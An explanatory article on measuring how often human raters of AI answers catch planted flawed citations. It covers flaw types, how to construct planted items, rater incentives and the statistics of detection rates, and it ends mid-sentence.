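# Planting Bad Citations to Measure How Often Raters Catch Them

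## Why rating teams plant bad citations

Companies that train AI models pay people, called *raters*, to judge the models' answers, and use the judgments as training data. Many of the answers cite links, references or quotations as evidence. A rater may approve an answer even though a citation leads nowhere, or leads to a source that does not support the claim. To measure how often this happens, a team can plant answers with known citation flaws in the raters' ordinary queue, without marking them as tests, and count how many the raters flag. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this in a live training queue and followed the results over training, so most of the evidence comes from studies with closely related designs.

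### From a rater's judgment to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, the *policy*, to produce answers that raters would score highly. In *WebGPT*, an early system with citations, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a rater chose the better of two answers to the same question. They used most of these to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives a single score to an answer and its references, given the question. The difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so a difference of 1 means a rater has about a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. The reward model then scored answers in place of the raters, either to train the policy by reinforcement learning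 or to pick the best of up to 64 drafts. Raters see only a small part of what a reward model scores, but if they tend to leave links unopened, that habit can affect all the scores.

The references were included so that raters could judge whether the quoted passages backed the claims. Otherwise, raters would have had to research each claim independently, which Nakano and colleagues thought difficult and subjective. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) took this further with DeepMind's GopherCite system. They made the model quote its evidence word for word, so that a rater had one passage to check instead of a whole web page.

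Even so, a rater's approval doesn't show that a source supports the answer, partly because of what the training process records. WebGPT's raters could mark each claim's level of support, but for most of the project those marks were optional in 90% of tasks, and only the final overall preference went into training. The instructions listed unsupported information first among the things to weigh, but raters also had to consider whether the answer addressed the question, how helpful it was and how coherent it was, so a good answer with one bad citation could still win. Menick and colleagues asked about plausibility and support separately, and the two ratings could differ. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage that described it but didn't mention its fame. The answer was rated plausible but not supported.

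Impressions of quality do not help much either. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate answers from four AI search engines with the citations hidden. The answers averaged 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness, but engines with more accurate citations tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.96. Four engines are too few to take that number seriously, but it suggests that a useful-looking answer is no evidence of good citations.

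A correct answer isn't evidence of good citations either. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of the results. An AI grader scored the answers against criteria written by physicians. The scores had essentially no relation to how well the cited pages supported the statements (a correlation of .01). So a rater who knows medicine could rightly approve an answer's content and still not know whether its citations support it.

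### Kinds of citation flaw

To distinguish the kinds of bad citation, suppose that a 2019 trial by a researcher named Okafor gave forty adults caffeine at 4 p.m., and that they fell asleep 25 minutes later than usual that night.

A *fabricated citation* is one to a source or quotation that does not exist. For example, the answer reports the 25-minute delay and credits "Okafor and Lind (2021)", a paper nobody wrote. To catch this, the rater has to look up the source or, for a quotation, search the source for the words. A dead link does not prove that a source was fabricated, because real pages also go offline. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented only if the archive held no copy. The archive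 has gaps, so this method can mistake a real link for an invented one.

A *misattributed citation* credits a real statement or finding to the wrong source. Here the answer gives the 25-minute delay correctly but cites a real paper by Brandt about daytime naps. The link works, so the rater has to open Brandt's paper and notice that the finding is missing. Tracing the finding back to Okafor takes another search. Some cases are borderline, such as a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors, title or year, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats as a different failure from inventing a paper. A team that records which items are flawed, and how, needs a rule for classifying them.

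A *non-supporting citation* leads to a real source that does not establish the claim. For example, an answer states that afternoon caffeine causes chronic insomnia and cites Okafor's trial, which measured a single night. Because the source is real and on topic, the rater has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim's exact wording. In a real case from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. Often the source supports part of the claim but omits or contradicts the rest. Liu and colleagues recorded this as partial support, between full support and none, and any team has to decide how incomplete the support must be to count as a flaw.

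Finally, an answer can make a claim *without any citation*. The caffeine answer might add, without a source, that one adult in five breaks caffeine down slowly. With no link to check, the rater has to go through the answer claim by claim and decide which ones needed a source. Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world, however obvious.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates the questions a reader has to ask about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A rater who only checks that links open is addressing the first question, and will catch many fabricated sources but miss misattributed ones and ones that don't support the claim.

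### How common the flaws are

All the figures here concern *natural flaws*, which models produce by themselves. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The engines differed widely, with 89.5% of Bing Chat's citations supporting their sentences, compared with 63.6% of YouChat's.

Those products are old now, but later studies still find many flaws. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated check of medical answers from seven models, in *Nature Communications*. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their own sources. Even when GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its individual statements were not fully supported. Agnoli and colleagues estimate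 that in the AI Overviews of September 2026, the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements the team could check, with a wide margin (45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

Fabricated citations are probably the smaller part of the problem. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the links from ten commercial models had apparently never existed. When they gave three newer models a link-checking tool, dead links of all kinds fell below 1%. There is no similarly quick fix for citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical research questions for AI agents, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to real papers. One AI judge found that 15.9% of these citations did not support the claim and another 46.7% supported it only partially. A second AI judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%.

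These percentages aren't comparable across studies because they depend heavily on who or what does the checking. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers over the same AI-written literature answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. Even 3% matters, because it means roughly one bad citation in an answer with thirty.

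### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

An answer is either flawed or sound, and a rater either flags it or passes it. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Rater flags it | Rater passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed answer** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound answer** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed answers that raters flag, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound answers that they flag, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes. A team needs both rates because a rater who flags every answer has a perfect detection rate.

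Ordinary rating data show only how many answers raters flagged and how many they passed. Suppose raters check 1,000 answers, flag 80 and pass 920. The team can re-check the 80 and might find 50 hits and 30 false alarms. The misses are among the 920, but nothing identifies them. With the same 80 flags, the raters could have missed 5 flawed answers and caught 91% of the total, or missed 300 and caught 14%.

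Agreement between raters does not show how often they catch bad citations, because two people who both leave a link unopened will agree. Nakano and colleagues did about 100 of the comparison tasks themselves and gave the same ones to all their raters. Raters matched the researchers 74% of the time and one another 73% of the time. These figures measure agreement about which answer is better, and raters with the same figures could have almost any detection rate. The team did not directly test whether WebGPT made fewer subtle false statements than GPT-3, because raters found such statements hard to spot.

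### Two ways to get an answer key

The team lacks an *answer key*, an expert-checked record of which answers are flawed and how. To get one, it can have experts re-check a sample of natural answers, or it can plant flaws.

The advantage of re-checking is that the flaws are real and appear in their real proportions, but it is slow. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, trained crowdworkers took about four minutes per answer and earned a dollar for each answer with citations. If one answer in twenty is flawed, finding a hundred flawed ones means checking about 2,000, which would take over 130 hours at that pace. Specialists cost far more than crowdworkers. In its account of SourceCheckup, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI describes the physicians' reviews as costly and time-intensive. The physicians also disagreed with one another more often than GPT-4 disagreed with their consensus.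 An answer key made this way therefore contains errors, including flawed answers marked as sound because the experts missed the flaw.

Better sampling can reduce the work. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that writes and audits legal answers, two annotators with legal training labeled 148 claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. The sample had 37 claims from each class, as assigned by the system's own audit, so that the rarer classes were large enough to measure. Because this mix doesn't match real answers, any overall rate has to be reweighted.

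Goo and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about leaving the whole job to an AI checker, even though the SourceCheckup result makes that look reasonable. Goo and colleagues' checkers mostly agreed about which citations were fine, but 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged were ones that another did not flag. This disagreement matters because an answer key has to be right about the flawed citations.

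Planting spares the team the search for flawed citations. The team takes an answer with sound citations and damages one of them, so it knows exactly what is wrong. It can make as many flaws of each kind as it needs. It can also count false alarms by mixing in *clean controls*, which are answers whose citations are known to be sound. Someone still has to confirm that each planted flaw is a real flaw and that the controls are clean, and raters spend paid time on answers that exist only as tests. But the team needs to damage only 100 answers to get 100 flaws, whereas re-checking required examining 2,000 answers to find that many.

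Raters' success at catching planted flaws may be a poor measure of their success at catching natural ones. Crude flaws are easy to catch. To check their raters, Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Raters accepted only 3.5% of these pairs, and some of those acceptances may have been correct, since a random sentence from a very short article can contain the answer. A team that planted flaws this crude would conclude that its raters catch almost all bad citations.

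Goo and colleagues measured how large the error can get, in an AI checker rather than in people. They made artificial mismatches by pairing claims with the wrong passage from the same paper, and set the checker's threshold so that it caught 90% of them. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of the claims in a separate dataset that human annotators had labeled unsupported, where the passage was on topic but did not establish the claim. Human raters' catch rate could be quite different, but they probably find on-topic mismatches harder to catch too. Resetting the threshold on examples like those the checker would meet in use raised the catch rate again, but also produced more flags to review. Teams that plant citations can do the equivalent by having experts collect some natural flaws first and modeling the planted ones on those.

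## Making a planted citation and placing it in the queue

Damaging one citation in a sound answer is simple in principle, but how it is done can change the detection rate even if the raters behave the same way.

### Starting from a sound answer

Suppose the paper on Okafor's invented caffeine trial reports that "participants fell asleep 25 minutes later than usual that night". One of the policy's answers includes the sentence "In a small trial, adults who had caffeine at 4 p.m. fell asleep about 25 minutes later that night," and links to the paper. The passage supports the claim, so the team can use this citation.

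The team also needs to check the rest of the answer for flaws. For *BUMP* (2022), a dataset of faulty summaries, annotators added one error to each existing summary, some of which may already have contained mistakes. That was acceptable because the edited summary was still worse than the original. In a rating queue, however, a rater may flag an answer for a flaw the team overlooked, and the team will wrongly record that the rater caught the planted one. If the team overlooks a flaw in a clean control, it will wrongly count a correct flag as a false alarm.

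AI raters may also remember the source from training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, guarded against this when building a set of 6,350 planted citation errors. They gave twenty AI models only the title, authors, journal and year of each candidate paper and asked ten questions about its contents. They used the paper only if no model answered any question correctly.

### Four ways to damage one citation

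The team can now turn the sound citation into four different flaws.

| Version | What the answer now contains | How a rater could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | The original sentence and link, plus: "As the paper puts it, 'afternoon caffeine pushed sleep back by nearly half an hour.'" The paper has no such words. | Search the paper for the quotation |
| Swapped source | The original sentence, with a link to Brandt's paper on daytime naps | Open the paper and notice that the finding is missing |
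| Overstated finding | "Caffeine at 4 p.m. delays sleep by about 25 minutes, even in people who have it every day," with the original link | Read the passage and notice that the trial covered one night |
| Dead link | The original sentence, with a web address that leads to an error page | Click the link |

The dead link mostly shows whether raters click at all, while the overstated finding demands the closest reading.

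If the team wants to fabricate a whole reference, it can copy the patterns that *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes. Models combined real surnames from a field into author lists for papers that don't exist, attached invented titles to real journals, and slightly reworded the titles of real papers. Rao and colleagues cite a hand count of 100 fabricated citations in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, of which 66% were complete inventions and 27% were real references with some details changed.

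*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a good natural example of an overstated finding. A study counted how many focus groups researchers typically ran, and a later paper cited it as recommending a number, though the study made no recommendation. When the team behind the study looked at articles citing it, they found this kind of misreading in about half.

### True claims and false claims

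In three of the four versions, the claim stays true, so a rater who knows sleep research has no reason to doubt it and can catch the flaw only by checking the citation. In the overstated version, the claim may be false, so a rater could mark it down from general knowledge without opening the paper. If raters caught more overstated findings than swapped sources, the team couldn't tell whether the raters had read more carefully or had disbelieved the claim.

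To separate the two, the team can attach the same kind of bad citation to a true claim and a false one. For example, one answer could cite Okafor's trial for the true statement that the body takes roughly five hours to clear half a dose of caffeine, which the trial never measured. Another could cite it for the false statement that this takes twenty minutes. The citation is equally bad in both, so any difference in how often raters catch it comes from the claim. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for AI errors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) likewise distinguish statements that are correct but unsupported by their source from those that are supported but wrong.

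In one of the closest studies to this design, *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) planted flaws by hand in answers to ten questions and showed the answers to crowdworkers. Correct answers came with a valid source or no source, while incorrect answers came with an invalid source or no source. Because every invalid source accompanied a false claim, the study omits the most informative combination, a true claim with a bad citation, and can't show how people respond to it.

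### How subtle to make the flaw

A team can get almost any detection rate by changing how hard the planted errors are to catch. Li and colleagues deliberately mixed two levels of difficulty. A reader can disprove a "surface" error, such as a delay of 45 minutes where Okafor reported 25, from one passage. A "deep" error requires reading further. For instance, the answer might apply the result to regular coffee drinkers, when a paragraph near the end of the paper says that Okafor excluded them.

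Some test builders go further and remove the easy flaws. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models plant errors in machine-learning papers, then discarded errors that the same model judged too easy or found again. After all the filters, 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, and only 7% of those written by GPT-5. Such filtering makes sense for ranking strong models, but it would be a mistake for a rating team, because the detection rate would then mostly reflect the filter. The team wants to know how often raters miss the flaws they meet in their normal work, so it should aim for the same mix of easy and hard flaws in the ones it plants.

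Getting this right is difficult, as Goo and colleagues' artificial mismatches showed. A similar gap appears in image captions. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can locate mistakes in them, and one Gemini model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planted mistakes and 0.10 on natural ones. The models ranked in much the same order on both, so planted flaws may still show which of two groups of raters is better, even when they greatly overstate how much either group catches.

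*HalluPeer* (2026) is more encouraging. An AI detector trained only on planted errors in peer reviews caught all 20 natural errors that annotators had found in 1,161 real reviews. However, its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, and 20 errors is a small sample. The result shows that planted errors can be useful for training a detector, but not that people catch planted and natural errors equally often.

### Hand-made, rule-made and model-written flaws

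People can write the flaws by hand. To make part of their dataset of 1,453 citations, Liu, Zhou and colleagues turned questions and answers about research papers into correct citing sentences. They then distorted the sentences, smoothed the grammar, and wrote down why each result was wrong, an explanation that can be used directly in an answer key. They sorted the errors into nine types, including wrong numbers, reversed findings, overgeneralization and partial evidence. Using a fixed list probably doesn't reduce variety much, since *BUMP* also let some annotators introduce any error they wanted, and nearly all of the results fitted its own list anyway.

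Hand-made flaws are a problem because people fall into habits when making them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined sentences that crowdworkers had written to agree with, contradict or go beyond a given sentence. To contradict it, they often added a word like "not". A simple program could often guess the right category from the new sentence alone.

Rules are faster and leave an exact record of the change. *CiteAudit* (2026) starts from verified references and alters their titles, author lists, years or identifiers. But rules can produce implausible citations. A rule that swaps in a random source may attach a paper on bridge design to a claim about caffeine, and a rater can reject that from the title. *CiteAudit* reports that a commercial detector behaved similarly on its planted references and on real fabricated ones. This is reassuring about the detector,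 but a person might notice different things. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) offers a better safeguard. It includes 2,450 rule-made references and 957 from real submissions, most of which a conference had rejected for fabricated references, so researchers can check whether a method does as well on the natural ones.

AI models are the easiest way to get many fluent overstatements, but the telltale patterns in their writing can be even stronger than in people's. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that crowdworkers had received for the same three-category task. They trained a classifier to guess the category without seeing the original sentence. It was right 72% of the time on the human-written sentences and 86% to 96% of the time on the models' sentences, compared with about a third by chance. GPT-4's stock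 contradiction was someone "swimming in a pool", a phrase that appeared more than 10,000 times. These models are old and newer ones may be less repetitive, but a team shouldn't assume so without testing.

One way around the problem is to leave the claim alone and change the evidence. Annotators for the dataset in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026) altered a paper's table or figure until it no longer supported the claim. The claim's wording then can't reveal that the citation was planted. Swapped sources and dead links already leave the claim unchanged. For overstated findings, the team would have to show raters an edited, stored copy of the source, since it can't edit Okafor's paper on the web.

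### Confirming the flaw and hiding the edit

Experts now have to confirm that the flaw is real. In the swapped-source example, Brandt's nap paper might mention Okafor's result in its introduction, which would give the claim some support. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of accident in *Tampered ML*, where they planted flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments. They rejected an edit if the changed detail matched another experiment in the same paper.

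Mistakes about what counts as a flaw can greatly distort the measured rate. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited references in surveys of AI research. Its first version reported that 17% were fabricated, but after the researchers fixed how they extracted and classified the references, the figure fell to about 0.14%.

The experts also have to confirm that there is no second flaw, which people are not very good at doing unaided. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that in an older dataset, annotators' explanations of what was wrong with each summary often left out other errors. To find these, the researchers had an AI model propose as many suspected errors as possible and asked people to judge each one. The same procedure would suit both planted items and clean controls.

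Experts need written guidelines for borderline cases. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three specialists labeled 1,444 natural citations after several pilot rounds, with the instructions revised after each. Their agreement was about 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme with separate labels for citations with minor inaccuracies and for those nobody can verify from the cited paper. When a citation has several problems, Li and colleagues label it by the first one a checker would meet. They ask whether a reader can find the source, then whether it is valid evidence, then whether the answer reports it faithfully, and finally whether the answer overstates its scope or strength.

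Li and colleagues also kept an item only if all three or four assigned experts agreed about it. This gives a clean answer key but leaves out citations that experts would argue about, which are common in real answers. As a result, planted items may make raters look better than they are.

Next, the team makes sure the edited answer looks like the others in the queue. Ebadian and colleagues had an AI model plan the flaw first and then make the smallest edit that would introduce it. The typical text was about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of it. They also screened out unnatural prose and other cues. Of the four caffeine versions, the fabricated quotation needs the most care, because it adds a sentence. If the policy rarely quotes its sources, raters could learn to distrust any quotation. To avoid this, the team could start from an answer that already contains a genuine quotation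 and change the quotation's wording, or put genuine quotations in some of the clean controls.

A text-only classifier like Proebsting and Poliak's is a useful final check. If it can tell planted answers from ordinary ones without seeing any sources, the text still contains some cue. Having a different model write the flaws may not remove that cue, since Proebsting and Poliak found that a classifier trained on one model's sentences also worked well on another's.

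### Assigning items at random

The team randomly assigns each rater at most one version of an answer, either the clean one or one of its four damaged versions. Łajewska and colleagues used a balanced form of this design. Each worker saw ten questions with one answer each, in random order, and could take part only once. Seeing several versions of an answer would have made the differences too obvious.

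When raters compare two answers to the same question, a flawed answer is too easy to catch next to its own sound original, because the rater only has to look at the one place where they differ. Ebadian and colleagues measured the effect in AI raters, which were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each text alone than when they saw both together. In a live queue, it is more realistic to pair the planted answer with a different answer to the same question and to vary which one comes first.

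The team also decides how often test items appear. In the image-labeling project behind *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), each task had a 10% chance of being a hidden test. A team that wants a more precise estimate needs more test items.

### Deciding what counts as a catch

The simplest rule, counting any low score as a catch, overstates the catch rate because raters give low scores for many reasons, including dull writing. Suppose 30% of raters give the swapped-source version a low score and 22% give the clean original one. The flaw then accounts for only about 8 percentage points. The team can attribute that difference to the flaw only because it assigned both versions at random.

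The stricter rule requires the rater to name the flaw. For AI raters, at least, this is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues asked eight AI models to sort correct and damaged citations into their ten categories. Every model scored above 89 out of 100 at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but the best score for identifying the exact category was about 60. A team that required the exact category would therefore report far more misses, many of them from raters who had seen the problem but described it differently.

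A reasonable middle course is to check whether the rater's explanation points to the planted flaw. Ebadian and colleagues did this when a model picked the sound version in one presentation order but not the other, since the correct pick might have been luck. They had a second model compare each explanation with the answer key. The explanation identified the flaw in roughly 76% to 92% of cases, depending on which model had made the choice, so most of these choices weren't lucky guesses.

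If raters can point to several suspicious places, the team has to limit how many. Xi and colleagues allowed ten excerpts per paper and capped their length, because a model could otherwise get credit for finding the error by highlighting everything. GPT-5 located 19.2% of the errors when only its top three excerpts counted and 39.1% when all ten did.

Another option is to ask raters a separate question about each part of the check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the link works, whether the source is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. One of its planted claims says that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum. The cited textbook covers Taylor series, so the source is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums. Okafor's paper would likewise be relevant to the overstated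 finding but not support it. The drawback is that separate questions tell raters what to check. Łajewska and colleagues avoided asking about sources because the question would have prompted workers to click the link. They instead asked workers how confident they were in the answer and had them explain their overall rating in a text box.

A team that wants to measure ordinary rating should use its ordinary form, with a comment box on every item. It can then report how much the flaw counts against an answer in training, based on the difference in scores, and how often raters noticed the flaw, based on their comments. Neither figure can replace the other, because a rater may notice a bad citation and still give the answer a high score.

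### Training data and the treatment of raters

Planted items should stay out of the reward model's training data. If a rater approves the swapped source and the approval goes into training, the reward model learns to give high scores to an answer that cites the wrong paper. Correct rejections are less harmful, but they could teach the reward model to recognize the team's editing habits instead of bad citations. The simplest rule is to exclude every judgment that involves a planted answer, including both halves of a comparison. Ebadian and colleagues ask others not to train on their data, and put a unique string in the released files so that developers can detect them. In a rating queue, a visible marker would reveal the test, so the label has to be in a field that raters can't see.

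Planted items also become less useful with repeated use. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that colluding workers can work out which items are tests when the pool is small. The team should show each rater only one version of the caffeine answer and should eventually retire all five versions together.

The result also depends on what raters know about the tests. Ebadian and colleagues found that two AI models were better at spotting flawed experiments when told that one of the two experiments contained a flaw. People would probably also check more carefully if they knew that a particular batch contained bad citations. A team can tell raters that some of their work includes test items, without saying which ones or what is wrong with them. This is fairer than saying nothing, and it shouldn't distort comparisons over time if the notice stays the same throughout.

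Giving feedback on individual tests is more disruptive. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that making test items visible to workers improved the accuracy of boxes drawn around objects in images by 7%. That is a good reason to use visible items for training, but raters who have seen them are no longer a fair sample of raters who haven't. The team should keep its training and measuring items separate.

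Finally, the team has to decide whether misses affect pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats test questions as a way for an AI company to reward effort that it can't observe directly. Some projects are harsher, such as *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, where workers who failed hidden tests lost access to the work. Penalties like these may make raters check more sources, but they may also make them flag sound answers to be safe. They are also hard to justify when a flaw is so subtle that a careful person could miss it. Łajewska and colleagues rejected workers who failed more than three of ten simple attention checks, but didn't penalize anyone for being fooled by a planted flaw.

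Even without penalties, pay limits how much checking raters can do. Łajewska and colleagues paid $3 for ten answers, based on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That covers about two and a half minutes per answer, including the time to respond to all the questions about it. The trained workers in the 2023 audit of AI search engines needed about four minutes to check an answer's citations. A low detection rate may then be due more to the budget than to the raters.

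## The arithmetic of detection rates

A detection rate is a simple fraction, but a team usually wants it in order to estimate something else, namely how many bad citations get past its raters. That takes some algebra and one large assumption. Suppose that raters catch 120 of 200 planted items, a detection rate of 60%, and flag 10 of 200 clean controls, a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the same weeks they flag 320 of 2,000 natural answers, or 16%. (These numbers are as invented as Okafor's trial.)

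### The margin of error on 60%

Another 200 planted items would probably give a slightly different count. If the true detection rate is *p*, the observed rate p̂ from *n* independent judgments varies around it with a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, it falls within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of the truth. So a sensible 95% interval contains every value of *p* for which

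$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the *Wilson interval*:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 120 out of 200, this gives about 53% to 67%.

The more familiar textbook interval uses p̂ in place of *p* in the standard error. It gives almost the same result here, but the difference matters for small groups and extreme rates. If raters caught all 20 dead links in a batch, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small tests of AI models and found that at 100 items, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson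 interval or a simple Bayesian one. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with fewer than 50 items and high rates, the textbook interval's coverage sometimes fell to 60% or lower.

### Repeated judgments by the same raters

These calculations treat the 200 judgments as independent, which they won't be if 20 raters make ten each. A rater who never opens links will miss most of their ten bad citations, and a careful rater will catch most of theirs. A tenth judgment from the same rater therefore adds less information than a first judgment from someone new.

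To see how much less, let ρ be the correlation between two judgments by the same rater, and let *B* be the number of judgments per rater. The variance of a rater's total has *B* terms for the individual judgments and *B*(*B*−1) terms for the pairs, each of the latter multiplied by ρ. Compared with independent judgments, the variance is larger by a factor of

$$1+\rho(B-1)$$

Statisticians call this the *design effect*. With ρ = 0.1 and ten judgments per rater, it is 1.9, so the 200 judgments carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Anglin recommends reducing this number further, because the team has seen only a few raters, and then using it in the Wilson formula. The interval then widens to about 50% to 69%. If five raters had made 40 judgments each, it would be 39% to 78%, which is too wide to be of much use.

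The same thing happens when many raters judge the same few planted items. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran AI code-review pipelines three times each on eight pieces of code with planted defects. One pipeline found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the runs are treated as independent, the difference is significant (p = 0.017). But the three runs on a piece of code usually all succeeded or all failed, so there were effectively only eight observations. When Kwon redid the test with the piece of code as the unit, p rose to 0.0625. Adding more pieces of code would have helped much more than adding more runs.

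Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this effect can be large in ordinary AI tests too. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. A team with 200 judgments should therefore report how many raters and how many different planted answers those judgments came from.

### Telling 60% from 50%

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new interface raises detection from 50% to 60%. With *n* planted items in each group, the standard error of the difference is

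$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The usual 5% significance test requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, so if the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, the team would miss it half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the team needs a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.8 × 0.7/√*n* gives 384 items per group. A slightly more exact calculation, which uses the average rate of 55% in the test, gives 388, so the team needs about 390.

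With 200 items per group, the chance of detecting the improvement is about 52%. Telling 60% from 55% takes about 1,530 items per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. The design effect multiplies these sample sizes, so a design effect of 1.9 raises the 390 to about 740.

One way to reduce the sample size needed is to have each rater work under both conditions, on different items, and compare each rater's two rates. A careless rater then lowers both rates, so the effect of the carelessness mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two AI models that have answered the same questions.

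### From flags to flawed answers

The team can now estimate how many natural answers are flawed. Call the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *a*, the overall flag rate *f* and the unknown share of flawed answers π. Raters flag a share *d* of the flawed answers and a share *a* of the sound ones, so

$$f = d\pi + a(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI raters, but the algebra is the same for human raters.

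In the example, π = (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 20%, so about 400 of the 2,000 natural answers are flawed. Raters catch 240 of them and miss 160. They also flag 80 of the 1,600 sound answers, for a total of 320 flags. They approve the other 1,680 answers, of which 160, about 9.5%, are flawed. This percentage is probably the most important figure for training, because it is the share of approvals that reward a bad citation.

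The estimate of 20% has its own margin of error, which comes from all three measured rates. With *n* natural answers, *m* planted items and *r* clean controls, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d-a}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\pi^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m}+(1-\pi)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{r}}$$

In the example, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 26%. This doesn't account for repeated judgments by the same raters. More than half of the variance comes from the clean controls, because most answers are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, then dividing the remaining test items between flawed and sound in the proportion that makes the interval narrowest.

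Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a real example of a correction based on too few controls. In an East African survey, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The test's false-alarm rate came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

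The correction can give impossible answers. If raters flagged 4% of natural answers and 5% of clean controls, the estimated share of flawed answers would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates were below zero on a movie dataset where the false-alarm rate was estimated from three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover defects from zero flags. Small values of *d* − *a* are also a problem, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error in the numerator.

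### When natural flaws are harder to catch

So far the calculation has used the same detection rate for natural flaws as for planted ones. If raters catch only 40% of natural flaws, the share of flawed answers becomes (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or about 31%. Raters then miss about 377 flawed answers, and about 22% of the approved answers are flawed, instead of 9.5%.

The ordinary rating data can't tell these two cases apart, because raters flag 16% of the answers in both. Many other combinations fit equally well:

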